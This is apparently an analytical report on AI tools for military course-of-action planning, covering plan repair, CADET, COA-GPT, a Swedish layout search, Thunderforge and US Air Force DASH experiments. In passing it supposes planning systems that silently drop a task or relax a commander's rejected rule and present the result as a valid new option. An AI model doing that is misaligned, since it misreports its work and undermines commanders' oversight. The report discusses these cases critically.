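Repairing a plan is not guaranteed to be quicker than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, compared the two in the worst case and found no provable gain in efficiency from reusing a plan. "Conservative" modification, which tries to keep as much of the old plan as possible, can be strictly harder than starting again, because the planner must both find a plan that works and work out how much of the old one it can keep.

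Worst cases may be rare, and Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, got more encouraging results from experiments. They define plan stability as how close the new plan stays to the old one. Their repair method preserved more of the original plan than replanning did, and it could also be faster. In one set of runs that Tewari cites, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0 per cent. The first steps are especially important to a headquarters because units are probably already preparing them. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) lists military operations among the possible applications, but Fox and colleagues tested planning algorithms, not staffs.

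Tewari quantifies stability by the disruption that each change causes for everyone who relied on the old plan. If software can produce either kind of revision without effort, planners should keep the repaired plan when the number of changes it avoids, multiplied by the disruption per change, outweighs the fresh plan's advantage in quality. At the river, a fresh plan might take the high ground an hour sooner but change 30 tasks, while a repair changes 6. The repair avoids 24 changes, so it is better if each change would take the battalions more than two and a half minutes of work, on the crude assumption that an hour of delay and an hour of their work are equally bad.

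Tewari's theory implies that when replanning is free, the only reason to keep a plan is that other people rely on it. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, developed the theory for AI agents and checked it numerically, without data from real headquarters. But it fits the breakdown of costs well. Software lowers the cost of producing a new plan but leaves the cost to subordinates largely unchanged. A tool that optimises afresh after every update will leave out the cost to subordinates unless somebody builds in a penalty for disruption. Setting this penalty is a command decision, much like weighting the criteria in a decision matrix.

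Limiting changes can also preserve a bad plan. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), a study of AI travel agents whose bookings fall through, puts feasibility first, because keeping accepted bookings doesn't make up for an itinerary that no longer works. Among itineraries that do work, fewer changes are generally better. A brigade could likewise check that a revised plan is viable before counting how many tasks have changed.

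Repairs to a plan also accumulate, and each one makes later adaptation harder, until it is better to rebuild. Tewari calls this "patch debt". Operation Plan 1003 looks like an example. After the 1998 update, it still resembled the 1991 war, and Rumsfeld wanted a different plan.

### Does cheaper re-planning strengthen control?

An updatable model can clearly give a commander more control before the orders go out, because it shortens the time a change takes. In the original river problem, the brigade had 12 hours to reach a decision, and the staff briefed the commander in the eleventh. If a substantial change takes eight hours, asking for one at that point puts the brigade seven hours over its limit. If it takes an hour and a half, the brigade is half an hour over, and a commander who dislikes the recommendation can reasonably insist on the change. Westerfield makes a similar case for contingency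 planning, where he says the existing process doesn't let planners change one variable and see what happens. Being able to do so would give real choice to a defence secretary who has only one prepared plan.

Whether the choice is good depends partly on the data. Hammond and Delts warn that planners who move data by hand may use outdated figures without realising it, and present live connections as the remedy. A live feed is better than last week's spreadsheet, but it is only as recent as the last report. If a battalion reported its fuel at noon and then drove all afternoon, the model will count fuel that the battalion has already burned when it plans the night's movement. A supply officer copying the figure by hand might have telephoned to check. Software should at least show the age of each figure and mark any option whose viability depends on an old one.

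A model's assumptions are harder to catch when its results look precise. SWAP's route planner gave the travel time for a single tank, and users had to add the extra time a whole unit needs. The cadets' manual mentioned this, but a commander who saw only an arrival time on a briefing slide would have no reason to ask about it. If the staff re-planned ten times, all ten plans would have the same fault. Seehuus and colleagues concluded from the cadets' feedback that users must know the models' limits, and suggested that officers will need to study them.

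A living plan has the same weakness, since its automatic triggers can monitor only the assumptions that somebody has connected to data. The brigade can connect "the river will not rise" to a gauge, but it has no gauge for "the enemy will believe the deception at the town". Price's criticism also applies here, because updating a plan quickly is different from reconsidering whether it is a good idea. An opinion piece on DefenseScoop claims that every existing US and NATO plan rests on assumptions that are no longer true. That claim is too sweeping, but where it is right, updating the data in those plans won't help much.

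Constant revision can directly weaken control. Battalion commanders who have received three different crossing sites in ten hours may reasonably wait for a fourth before committing, and a company that missed the last update may still follow the previous one. The plan on the brigade commander's screen is then correct, but units aren't carrying it out.

As a precaution, the brigade commander could decide in advance when the plan may change. He or she could release minor changes together at fixed times, allow an immediate change only if the current plan is no longer viable, and permit no change of site after the bridge trucks leave the main road. In the 24-hour example, the model saves six and a half hours, but the battalions get that time only if the brigade stops revising the plan.

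## How do planning systems take a commander's corrections?

Quick re-planning helps a commander only if the software can take in the changes the commander wants. If a commander says a plan is "too exposed", a staff officer can ask what that means, but a planning system has to turn the remark into something it can compute with, such as a new time, a forbidden area or a sentence in a prompt. Different designs accept different kinds of remark. Producing options quickly is no longer the hard part. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes an experiment in which AI systems produced them in under a minute.

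### CADET expands a sketch

In CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which dates from around 2000, the planner supplied the idea and the software worked out the details. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) explain that they avoided game-theoretic methods partly because a program that generates its own strategy is hard to keep to the user's strategy.

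The planner first entered a digital version of the usual sketch and statement, typically with 5 to 50 units and 2 to 20 high-level tasks, including some for the enemy. Timing rules linked the tasks, for example by requiring one to start at least 30 minutes before another. CADET then broke the tasks down in batches of 10 to 20 activities, taking the most important and most constrained first. For each batch, it assigned units, set times, chose routes, and estimated losses and supplies. It also added likely enemy reactions and a counteraction to each, but stopped there because longer chains of guesses added detail without helping the user. After about 20 seconds on a laptop, the planner had a schedule of up to 500 actions.

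The planner could then change the sketch and run the expansion again, or edit the schedule directly. Reaching a satisfactory plan typically took 5 to 30 minutes. CADET could also pause after each batch to let the planner intervene, but users typically tried this only a few times. Once they trusted the results, they expanded the whole plan at once and corrected it afterwards.

CADET displayed its plans as a synchronisation matrix, a format that staffs know well, but users still struggled to follow them. Kott and colleagues suspect that the matrix works as shorthand for one's own thinking but not for explaining somebody else's. This limits how well planners can correct a plan, because they have to find a fault before they can fix it.

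Unusually, CADET finished a plan even if a task couldn't start in time or a unit lacked supplies, and highlighted the conflict. Users often knew a solution that the program's rules didn't cover. Sometimes they decided to accept the problem, as in the developers' example, "I am willing to accept this risk in this particular situation". If the program had repaired the plan without telling them, users couldn't have made that decision.

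The developers compared CADET's plans for five brigade attacks with plans that staffs had written by hand in Army exercises. A retired officer first edited CADET's plans, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the entries, though this reflects only one person's view of what needed correcting. The developers put the effort at 0.4 person-hours per plan, excluding the time needed to enter the sketch, against an estimated 16 for a staff. They disguised some of CADET's plans as staff plans and some staff plans as CADET's, and nine serving or recently retired officers graded them without knowing where they came from. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the staffs' 4.4, where 5 meant typical quality. The grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so nine judges could easily have missed a real difference.

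### COA-GPT rewrites on request

The first version of COA-GPT, the Army research laboratory's platform, used a general language model for all the drafting. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo and a related model that could also read images, both now long out of date. According to the laboratory's July 2026 release, researchers can swap components of the current platform without rebuilding it. The current platform may therefore not share the 2024 version's limits.

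The model's fixed instructions described its role as a commander's assistant and included short extracts from doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence, and a template for its answers. Each option needed a name, an overview and one command for every friendly unit. The command could be either to move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The user then supplied the mission, a description of the terrain, a list of all units with their positions and, in some runs, a map image.

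The model returned its options within seconds, and the software drew them on a map. The user picked one and commented on it in writing, and the model wrote a new version. Once the user approved a plan, the software simulated it and reported the results.

Goecks and Waytowich tested this in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy, which mostly held fixed positions. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or retreating over a bridge. The researchers also counted losses on each side. They generated five plans for each variant of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times.

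The comparison used published results from two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. One built its training sequence from a single human demonstration and needed 112,000 simulated battles. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times.

Without any feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the learning programs, and the version with images scored about the same as those programs. The researchers then gave the same two comments on every plan. The first was that both friendly aviation units should attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second was that only the scout should go to one bridge, and the other ground units should split into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. The plans changed accordingly, average scores rose, and the spread between plans narrowed. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of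 the human expert's average.

This is good evidence that the model could follow a precise instruction. But people who knew the game wrote the second comment, which practically specifies the plan. The experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a vague or mistaken comment. A narrower spread is also unsurprising when every plan follows the same two orders.

COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, even after feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human expert and the learning programs could give new orders throughout. This also limits the corrections a commander could make. COA-GPT could not put an ordinary instruction such as "Hold the tanks back until the scout has taken the bridge" into a plan, even if the model understood it, because neither command allows a unit to wait.

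### A search through thousands of layouts

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), from Sweden's defence research agency, describes a different approach, meant to advise a mechanised battalion both before and during fighting. A course of action starts as a layout that assigns each platoon to one of 14 areas, or "boxes", on a peninsula north of Stockholm. Sixteen platoons can be laid out in about two billion billion ways, far too many to test.

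The program starts with 256 layouts chosen to cover the possibilities evenly. It simulates each one against an enemy force advancing along fixed routes and gives it a score. The simulation uses US Army tables to estimate losses. The program then makes new layouts from the better ones, either by moving one platoon, usually to a nearby box, or by mixing two layouts. Each new layout that scores well enough replaces the worst of the 256. If the battalion wins a fight, the simulation also tries various next moves for the surviving platoons.

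With ten platoons, the program tests about 4,500 layouts in around seven and a half minutes on 12 processor cores. It can show its best result so far at any time, which helps a commander who can't wait for it to finish.

Schubert and colleagues object to showing only the best layout, because the commander could then only accept or reject it and might end up ignoring the system. Many of the best layouts are nearly identical, so the program groups similar ones and displays the ten best groups. In a test with seven platoons, it sorted the layouts into 51 groups, only two of which contained a layout that stopped the enemy. Eight of the ten groups on the commander's screen therefore led to defeat. The display is still useful because it shows how limited the options are, but it offers much less choice than ten groups suggest.

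In Schubert and colleagues' system, a user can set the available platoons and some simulation parameters. They don't describe a way to tell the system "keep that layout, but leave box 8 empty", and they list the interaction between the system and the decision-maker among the open questions.

### A proposal that follows the planning steps

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes using different software for different planning steps. A language model extracts the assigned tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Other programs generate options from those tasks, terrain data and an estimate of the enemy's positions. A wargaming model then tests the options, and the system recommends one based on its chance of success, expected damage and reliability. Park, Shim and Kim, who work for South Korean defence bodies and a university,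 haven't tested the design.

Splitting the work this way should make some errors easier to correct. If the language model misreads the division's order, the commander could fix the task itself instead of objecting to every option that follows from it. The enemy map also helps because it shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines, so a commander who doubts an option can see whether it depends on an estimate.

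Park and colleagues want the interface to explain how the system reached each result, where an option gains or loses its advantage, and which parts may need adjusting. They say much less about how the system should handle the commander's adjustments. They leave final authority with human commanders, but the design still needs a way to link a commander's objection to the step that caused the problem.

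### What is public about Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a US project to use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for planning at major headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that Microsoft would supply language models and Anduril its Lattice software, and that the Indo-Pacific and European commands would be the first users. The Pentagon wanted the system to summarise information, draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages and risks. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, adds that agents would "refine proposed courses of action".

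In May 2025 Bob Stephenson, an Indo-Pacific Command official, said the command was using a language model to assess courses of action (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). An IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes agents that criticise war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. In that use, planners receive corrections from the software rather than giving them, and they can ignore a bad criticism without having to repair a bad plan.

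The same article quotes Dan Tadross of Scale AI, who wants to move operators from "in the loop" (micromanaging a single process) to "on the loop" (judging the options that agents generate). He uses the terms loosely, since a commander who must approve an option before anything happens is still in the loop in the ordinary sense. But the staff officer who used to build that option may now see only the result.

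Bryce Goodman, who leads the programme, gives the example of a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simple route check would catch that error but not the broader fault he describes, which is an answer that seems thoughtful without any coherent reasoning behind it.

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, promises to cut planning time by 36 per cent and mentions results from Thunderforge. The figure is the vendor's own, given without a baseline or method. Even if it is right, a contingency plan that takes 24 months would still take more than 15. None of these accounts explains how a planner corrects a draft.

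### Changing one element

The four documented designs compare as follows.

| Design | Change one element | Combine two options | Reject with a binding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET | Edit the sketch or the schedule | Draw a merged sketch | Redraw the sketch or alter the program's rules |
| COA-GPT (2024) | Write a comment and get a new plan | Ask for it in writing | Write a comment, with no separate check |
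| Schubert and colleagues | No method described | Random mixing within the search | No method described |
| Park and colleagues | Interface indicates what may need adjusting | No method described | No method described |

To change one element of a plan properly, software must update everything that depends on it and leave everything else alone. Linked data models are built to update the dependent elements. Leaving the rest alone is harder for a language model that writes a complete new plan after every comment, because any of the 16 units' commands could change along with the one the user mentioned. In the COA-GPT test, the researchers' second comment specified "not the aviation", which protected their first correction, but a tired commander may not remember to protect every earlier decision.

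An ordinary program can compare the plan before and after the commander's correction and list every command that differs. If the commander asked to move one unit and four have moved, the other three moves need an explanation.

CADET had the opposite weakness. A planner could change one line of the schedule without changing the other 499, but the program generated the schedule from the sketch, so a later change to the sketch could overwrite the edit unless the software had stored it separately. Planners often make such edits because they know something that isn't in the program, and those edits are the most important to keep.

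### Combining two options

A commander who asks to combine two options usually has particular parts in mind. The mixing step in Schubert and colleagues' method instead picks each platoon's position at random from one of the two parent layouts, with equal probability. If ten platoons have different positions in the two layouts, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so a single mix has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the one the commander wants. Random mixing is a sensible way to search, since the program can discard thousands of bad combinations, but it doesn't carry out a commander's instruction.

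The brigade at the river shows how an instruction to combine two options can require one unit to be in two places at once. In the farm-track option, the only engineer company builds the bridge from 22:00 to 02:00. In the town option, the same company clears mines from the road to the riverbank from 23:00 to 01:00 and then builds the bridge there. The commander wants to cross at the farm track but keep the mine clearance at the town, because it would make the fake crossing there more convincing. Each option works by itself, but the combination needs the company at both sites, which are an hour apart by road, from 23:00 to 01:00.

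The system must first recognise that both options use the same company, even if it is called "the engineers" in one and "the bridge company" in the other. It must then check the times, including driving time. The company can do both jobs only if it finishes one at least an hour before starting the other, which it can't do here.

The system also needs a record of what each job is for. If it had no record that the mine clearance was part of the deception, the scheduler could move the clearance to 03:00, an hour after the tanks start crossing, and the plan would still pass every check on time and equipment.

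If half the company takes twice as long over each job, the main ways out are these:

| Solution | Mines cleared | Bridge ready | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the bridge first | 05:00 | 02:00 | Clearance is too late to deceive anyone |
| Clear the mines first, from 20:00 | 22:00 | 03:00 | Crossing starts an hour late and the enemy gets more warning |
| Split the company, then reunite it at the bridge | 03:00 | 05:00 | Crossing starts three hours late |
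| Drop the clearance | Never | 02:00 | Deception is weaker |
| Borrow a second company | 01:00 | 02:00 | Division must have one to lend |

Software can calculate every time in this table, but the times aren't enough to decide whether a better deception is worth an hour's delay. That depends on the intent and on how much risk the commander, and perhaps the division, will accept.

CADET scheduled units over time, so it could represent this conflict, and its highlighting of problems would be useful here. The 2024 version of COA-GPT allowed only one command per unit, so its output could not show the two jobs clashing. It would have had to drop one of them, though its written overview might still have described both. Schubert and colleagues' layouts give each platoon one position at a time, which also prevents double-booking but leaves no way to describe two engineering jobs.

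Newer planners add a separate check. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) warns that language models can produce conflicting actions and plans that exceed the available resources. In its design, other agents draft the plan, and a validator tests it against fixed limits and makes the system retry if it fails. This would probably catch the double-booked company. But if the retry drops the mine clearance, the commander will receive a workable plan without learning that the system made that choice. The validator's report should reach the commander along with the corrected plan.

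### Rejecting with a reason

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, requires a person to approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. Rejecting a recommendation stops it, but the agents could make the same mistake in the next one unless they receive the reason for the rejection.

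A commander's reason for rejecting a plan can constrain the system's next plan only if it becomes a rule that the system can check. Suppose the brigade commander rejects crossing at the town because the enemy battalion can fire on the crossing. The rule might be "never cross at the town", "never cross within range of a known enemy" or "cross under fire only if our artillery is hitting the enemy first". Each rule leaves a different set of options. If the enemy moved away before midnight, the ban on the town would also still apply, even though the reason for it had gone. A well-designed system would restate the rule in its own terms, ask the commander to confirm the rule and how long it applies, and test every later option against it.

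Rules can also combine to exclude every option. If the commander rejects the town because of enemy fire and the farm track because it is slow, there is nowhere left to cross. The system should then report which two rules conflict. If it relaxes one without telling the commander and presents the result as a new option, he or she may approve something already rejected.

The 2024 version of COA-GPT treated a commander's reason for rejecting an option as another comment in the conversation. The model would probably follow it, and today's models are much better at this, but the published design had no separate test of whether the model had done so. CADET's users could change the program's rules through a point-and-click editor. A changed rule would have applied to the next attempt and every later plan, which is more than a commander usually intends when rejecting one option.

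A system can record a correction without using it. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 50 invented scenarios for comparing planning programs. One of its inputs described how to frame the scenario, for example as favourable to one side. The program stored this input but ignored it, so a test of how sensitive the plans were to framing gave a result of exactly zero. After the developers repaired the program, framing had a measurable effect. A planning system could treat a commander's reason in the same way, showing it on the screen while generating the same plans as before. A developer can easily check for this by running the system with and without the reason and comparing the plans.

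Even a correction that changes the plan may leave the original problem in place. In another experiment by Vidra and colleagues, a group of programs proposed plans, opposing programs attacked them, and the system revised the two best by adding measures against the strongest criticism. The final choice was a revised plan in 76 per cent of scenarios. But the revisions reduced the pressure from the opponent by only 0.002, against an average of 0.615, and the true effect could have been zero. The revised plans scored better largely for other reasons. A commander who rejects an option because of a particular danger should therefore check how the new option deals with that danger, regardless of its total score.

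### What developers settle beforehand

A commander can correct only what the system allows to vary, and developers settle much of the rest before the first option appears. The two commands and the scoring in Goecks and Waytowich's system are examples. Crossing a bridge adds 10 points and losing a friendly unit subtracts 10, so a unit that crosses and is then destroyed leaves the total the same as if it had stayed safely where it was.

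Schubert and colleagues publish their scoring formula, so it is possible to work out what it implies. The program looks for the lowest value of:

enemy strength left + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

Strength here means combat value, with a full armoured battalion counted as 1. Enemy losses are the enemy's starting strength minus what is left, so the formula ranks layouts in the same order as 1.1 × enemy strength left − 0.2 × own strength left. Destroying one more unit of enemy strength improves the score by 1.1, while losing one more unit of own strength worsens it by 0.2. The program will therefore accept losing up to 5.5 units of own strength to destroy one more unit of enemy strength.

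That may be right for a battalion that has to stop a breakthrough almost regardless of its own losses, but it is a poor choice for one that must fight again tomorrow. In an invented comparison, one layout leaves the enemy with 0.10 and the battalion with 0.30, and another leaves 0.15 and 0.50. The first scores better under the formula, where lower is better, at 0.05 against 0.065. If the commander raised the weight on own losses from 0.2 to 0.55, the exchange rate would fall to 2 and the second layout would score better. The commander needs to see this rate before the search starts, because the program uses it to choose which layouts to keep, and re-sorting the final list can't restore the ones it discarded.

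The benchmark by Vidra and colleagues also has preset weights of 0.5 for effectiveness, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for risk. The benchmark itself is unlikely to be used in battle, but default settings tend to be carried over into products. Thunderforge's settings aren't public.

Developers also decide what the enemy can do. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, the enemy platoons follow their assigned routes however the battle goes, unless they are destroyed, and terrain and weather don't affect the fighting. Park and colleagues would test options against the enemy's most likely course of action, while NATO prefers to include the most dangerous one as well. In CADET, by contrast, the planner entered the enemy's expected tasks and could change them. A brigade commander who expected the enemy's tanks to turn south after the first clash could have added that to CADET's sketch. When the enemy's routes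 are fixed, the commander can only reject the resulting options, and the next set will rest on the same assumption.

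## How sound are courses of action generated by machines?

A commander who can correct a machine's options still needs to know how often those options would work. The most widely quoted figures come from three US Air Force experiments in 2025, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build AI tools, and military operators tried them in simulated combat. In the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable, against 48 per cent of those that people produced.

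The operators were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Their courses of action cover minutes or hours and are much smaller than a brigade's river crossing. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the Air Force has broken command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each sprint covered one of the 13. The first dealt with what could be done about an object of interest, the second with which weapon or unit would do it best, and the third with the supporting actions it would need. Only the third was strictly about generating courses of action, though officials also use the term for the second.

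### Three sprints

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first sprint, held in April 2025. Four companies and a military coding team built the tools. US and Canadian battle managers first played a scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the prototypes. With the tools, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

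The crews always did the unassisted run first, so they had some practice by the time they used the tools. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed. The finding about errors is less certain, because a slightly easier second scenario could hide a real difference. In the Norwegian trial of SWAP, roughly half the groups started with the software, which guards against such order effects.

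In the second sprint, in July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools to choose the best available weapon system for a target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment, said the tools generated 10 courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times faster per option. But Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, put the gain at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In the same article, one of the battle managers estimated that the process took 10 minutes without the tools. The tools were clearly much faster, but the size of the gain depends on what is being timed, and nobody has publicly reconciled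 these numbers.

Accounts of quality also differ. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as people. Claude said that some of the software's options weren't completely viable and that the errors were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. Both accounts could be right, since people make mistakes as well. But at the same error rate, software that generates many more options also generates many more faulty ones. Two vendors each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 per cent were invalid, each problem would have about 90 bad solutions.

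Ohlund said that about 70 per cent of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. Roughly two thirds or more of that vendor's invalid recommendations therefore had the same cause.

The Air Force caused some of the errors. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that the software had given wrong answers in some experiments because nobody had supplied it with weather variables. A person would have considered the weather without being told. Claude blamed the two-week limit, which left no time to build proper checks. A longer project could fix both problems, but a headquarters at war will also have gaps in its data that it won't always know about.

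The third sprint, in September 2025, again had six industry teams and one military team, now with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to DVIDS, the AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

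### Where the 97 per cent came from

Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97 per cent figure comes from one company, whose developers had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores or the best human crew's, so the comparison is between the best of several tools and a typical result for people.

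The organisers had also deliberately made the task hard for people. Participants had an hour for problems involving air, sea, space and cyberspace, although most had trained only for air operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included statistics on missiles and jammers, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

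Staff in a real war would also be tired and face unfamiliar problems, so 48 per cent may be a fair guide to how they would perform in those conditions, but it's a poor guide to how an experienced staff would do at its normal work.

The third sprint hardly tested the software on weather, its known weakness from the second. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but that definition doesn't cover the infrared error, in which a sensible plan left out one relevant fact.

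It is also unclear how precise the percentages are, because the number of options behind them is unpublished. If the best tool produced 33 options and 32 passed, its true pass rate could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent, whereas if it produced 1,000 and 970 passed, the rate is almost certainly between 95 and 99 per cent.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This is consistent with the 97 per cent figure, because a plan can pass a viability test and still need work. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps to an executable plan.

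### Joining the steps together

The follow-on experiment in May 2026, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH), connected the three functions from 2025. A program built by the Air Force's research laboratory let one company's software pass its results to another's. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking but with the tool could complete five or six in that time.

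Henley gives no viability figure for MASH. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" resembled the earlier results. No technical report on DASH or MASH seems to be public, so the evidence for all four experiments consists of press releases and interviews.

Accuracy matters more when steps are linked, because later tools build on earlier tools' mistakes. If each step is right 97 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of three steps is right 91 per cent of the time and a chain of 13 is right 67 per cent of the time. People checking the results between steps could make the chain more accurate, but would also slow it down.

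Operators in MASH also acted as evaluators, while the developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response. Elizabeth Frost, the research laboratory's lead for the event, reported a marked rise in the volume and quality of courses of action in the second week. Working this closely with operators is a good way to improve a tool, but a test of soundness also needs scenarios and judges that are new to the developers.

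### What viability leaves out

The Air Force hasn't published its scoring rule. Ohlund said the systems considered risk, fuel, time, routing and the mix of forces, so a viable option presumably stays within such limits. NATO's five tests also cover whether the gains justify the losses and whether the plan accomplishes the mission.

The largest omission from the published results is the enemy's reaction. Suppose a force can cross a river at a town or by a farm track, and both crossings are viable, meaning the force has the fuel, time and equipment for either. Using invented scores, crossing at the town is worth 80 points if the enemy's tanks stay away and 30 if they arrive, while the farm track is worth 65 and 60. The town is better only if the chance of the tanks arriving is below one in three, and a viability score doesn't measure that chance.

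The results also leave out political aims, harm to civilians and fit with the commander's intent, though the experiments may have taken them into account. The tools in the second sprint could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent, and those in the first had to respect the rules of engagement. But the 97 per cent figure doesn't show whether an option served the intent well or how many civilians it endangered. For example, shelling the town before crossing there might get the brigade over the river on time but make the mission politically worthless.

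Viability also measures each option separately, so a tool could score 100 per cent by offering ten small variations of one safe plan and leaving out a much better one. The Air Force had anticipated this problem. At a forerunner of DASH in September 2024, evaluators also assessed completeness, which Henley describes in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* as whether the software had considered every available asset and choice. The call for proposals for the course-of-action sprint, listed on the tenders website BidNet Direct, included the questions of how many opportunities for a decision the team missed and how confident the operator was in the solution. The answers would be more useful to a commander than another figure for speed, but they haven't appeared.

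### Better tests

The most direct alternative is to fight the plan and score the result. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) did this for RAID, a system that predicted enemy moves and recommended responses. Commanders in a simulated battle had to follow its general recommendations, departing from them only as needed. Over nine pairs of runs, commanders with RAID averaged 75.5 points and those with a human staff averaged 72.3. The standard deviation was 10 points, so the 3.2-point lead could easily be due to chance unless the differences within pairs varied much less than the scores. However, the score takes account of an enemy who reacts, which viability doesn't.

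Simulated battles with human players are slow to run. Vidra and colleagues automate the enemy in their benchmark by generating responses to a fixed plan. In one version, the program generates eight candidate responses and uses the strongest, but even that may be far weaker than what a capable enemy would do. They also measure selection regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. In the river example, a commander who picks the town and then meets the tanks has a regret of 30 points.

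Faster simulation would allow many more responses. DARPA's *improving battle planning through ai* seeks simplified physical models that can evaluate courses of action 100,000 times faster than real time. A ten-hour operation would then take about a third of a second, compared with almost an hour and a half in SWAP. But greater speed doesn't make the simulated enemy realistic. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the service plans to use the same AI tools for both sides in wargames, but that adversaries may think differently. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate".

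*WARBENCH* (2026) uses expert-written checklists to assess compliance with legal limits. A language model applies them to each generated course of action, checking whether the system under test recognised the necessary constraints and stayed within the permitted actions. This can catch a plan that ignores a protected site if the checklist includes such sites.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) applies expert checklists to mission analysis, the planning step before courses of action are developed. The researchers work for Scale AI (the main Thunderforge contractor) and Data Machines. They gave twenty language models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and had another model grade the resulting briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items. In one crisis, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while preparing plans for regime change, which its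 forces may carry out only if national leaders decide on it. A good brief must keep the two apart, because mixing them would support the claim that the protection is a pretext for invasion, a mistake that checks of fuel or routing would not catch.

The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the models, briefs contained 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those the model had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. Each brief also contained three to five of the errors the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

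The models did worst at identifying the information the commander would need (31 per cent) and did little better on decision points (38 per cent). The weakness on decision points matters because planners use them to reserve choices for a person. If the software misses one, nobody may notice until units are already committed to a route.

These figures can't show whether people would do better, since no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. The standard is also inexact. When four qualified planners graded the same 190 items, they split evenly on 26 of them. Viability is more clear-cut, which may be one reason experiments report it.

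### Reading a list with hidden errors

Suppose a commander receives ten options and knows how often the tool's options are viable. If errors are independent, the list looks like this:

| Options that are viable | Faulty options expected in ten | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 70% | 3 | 97% |

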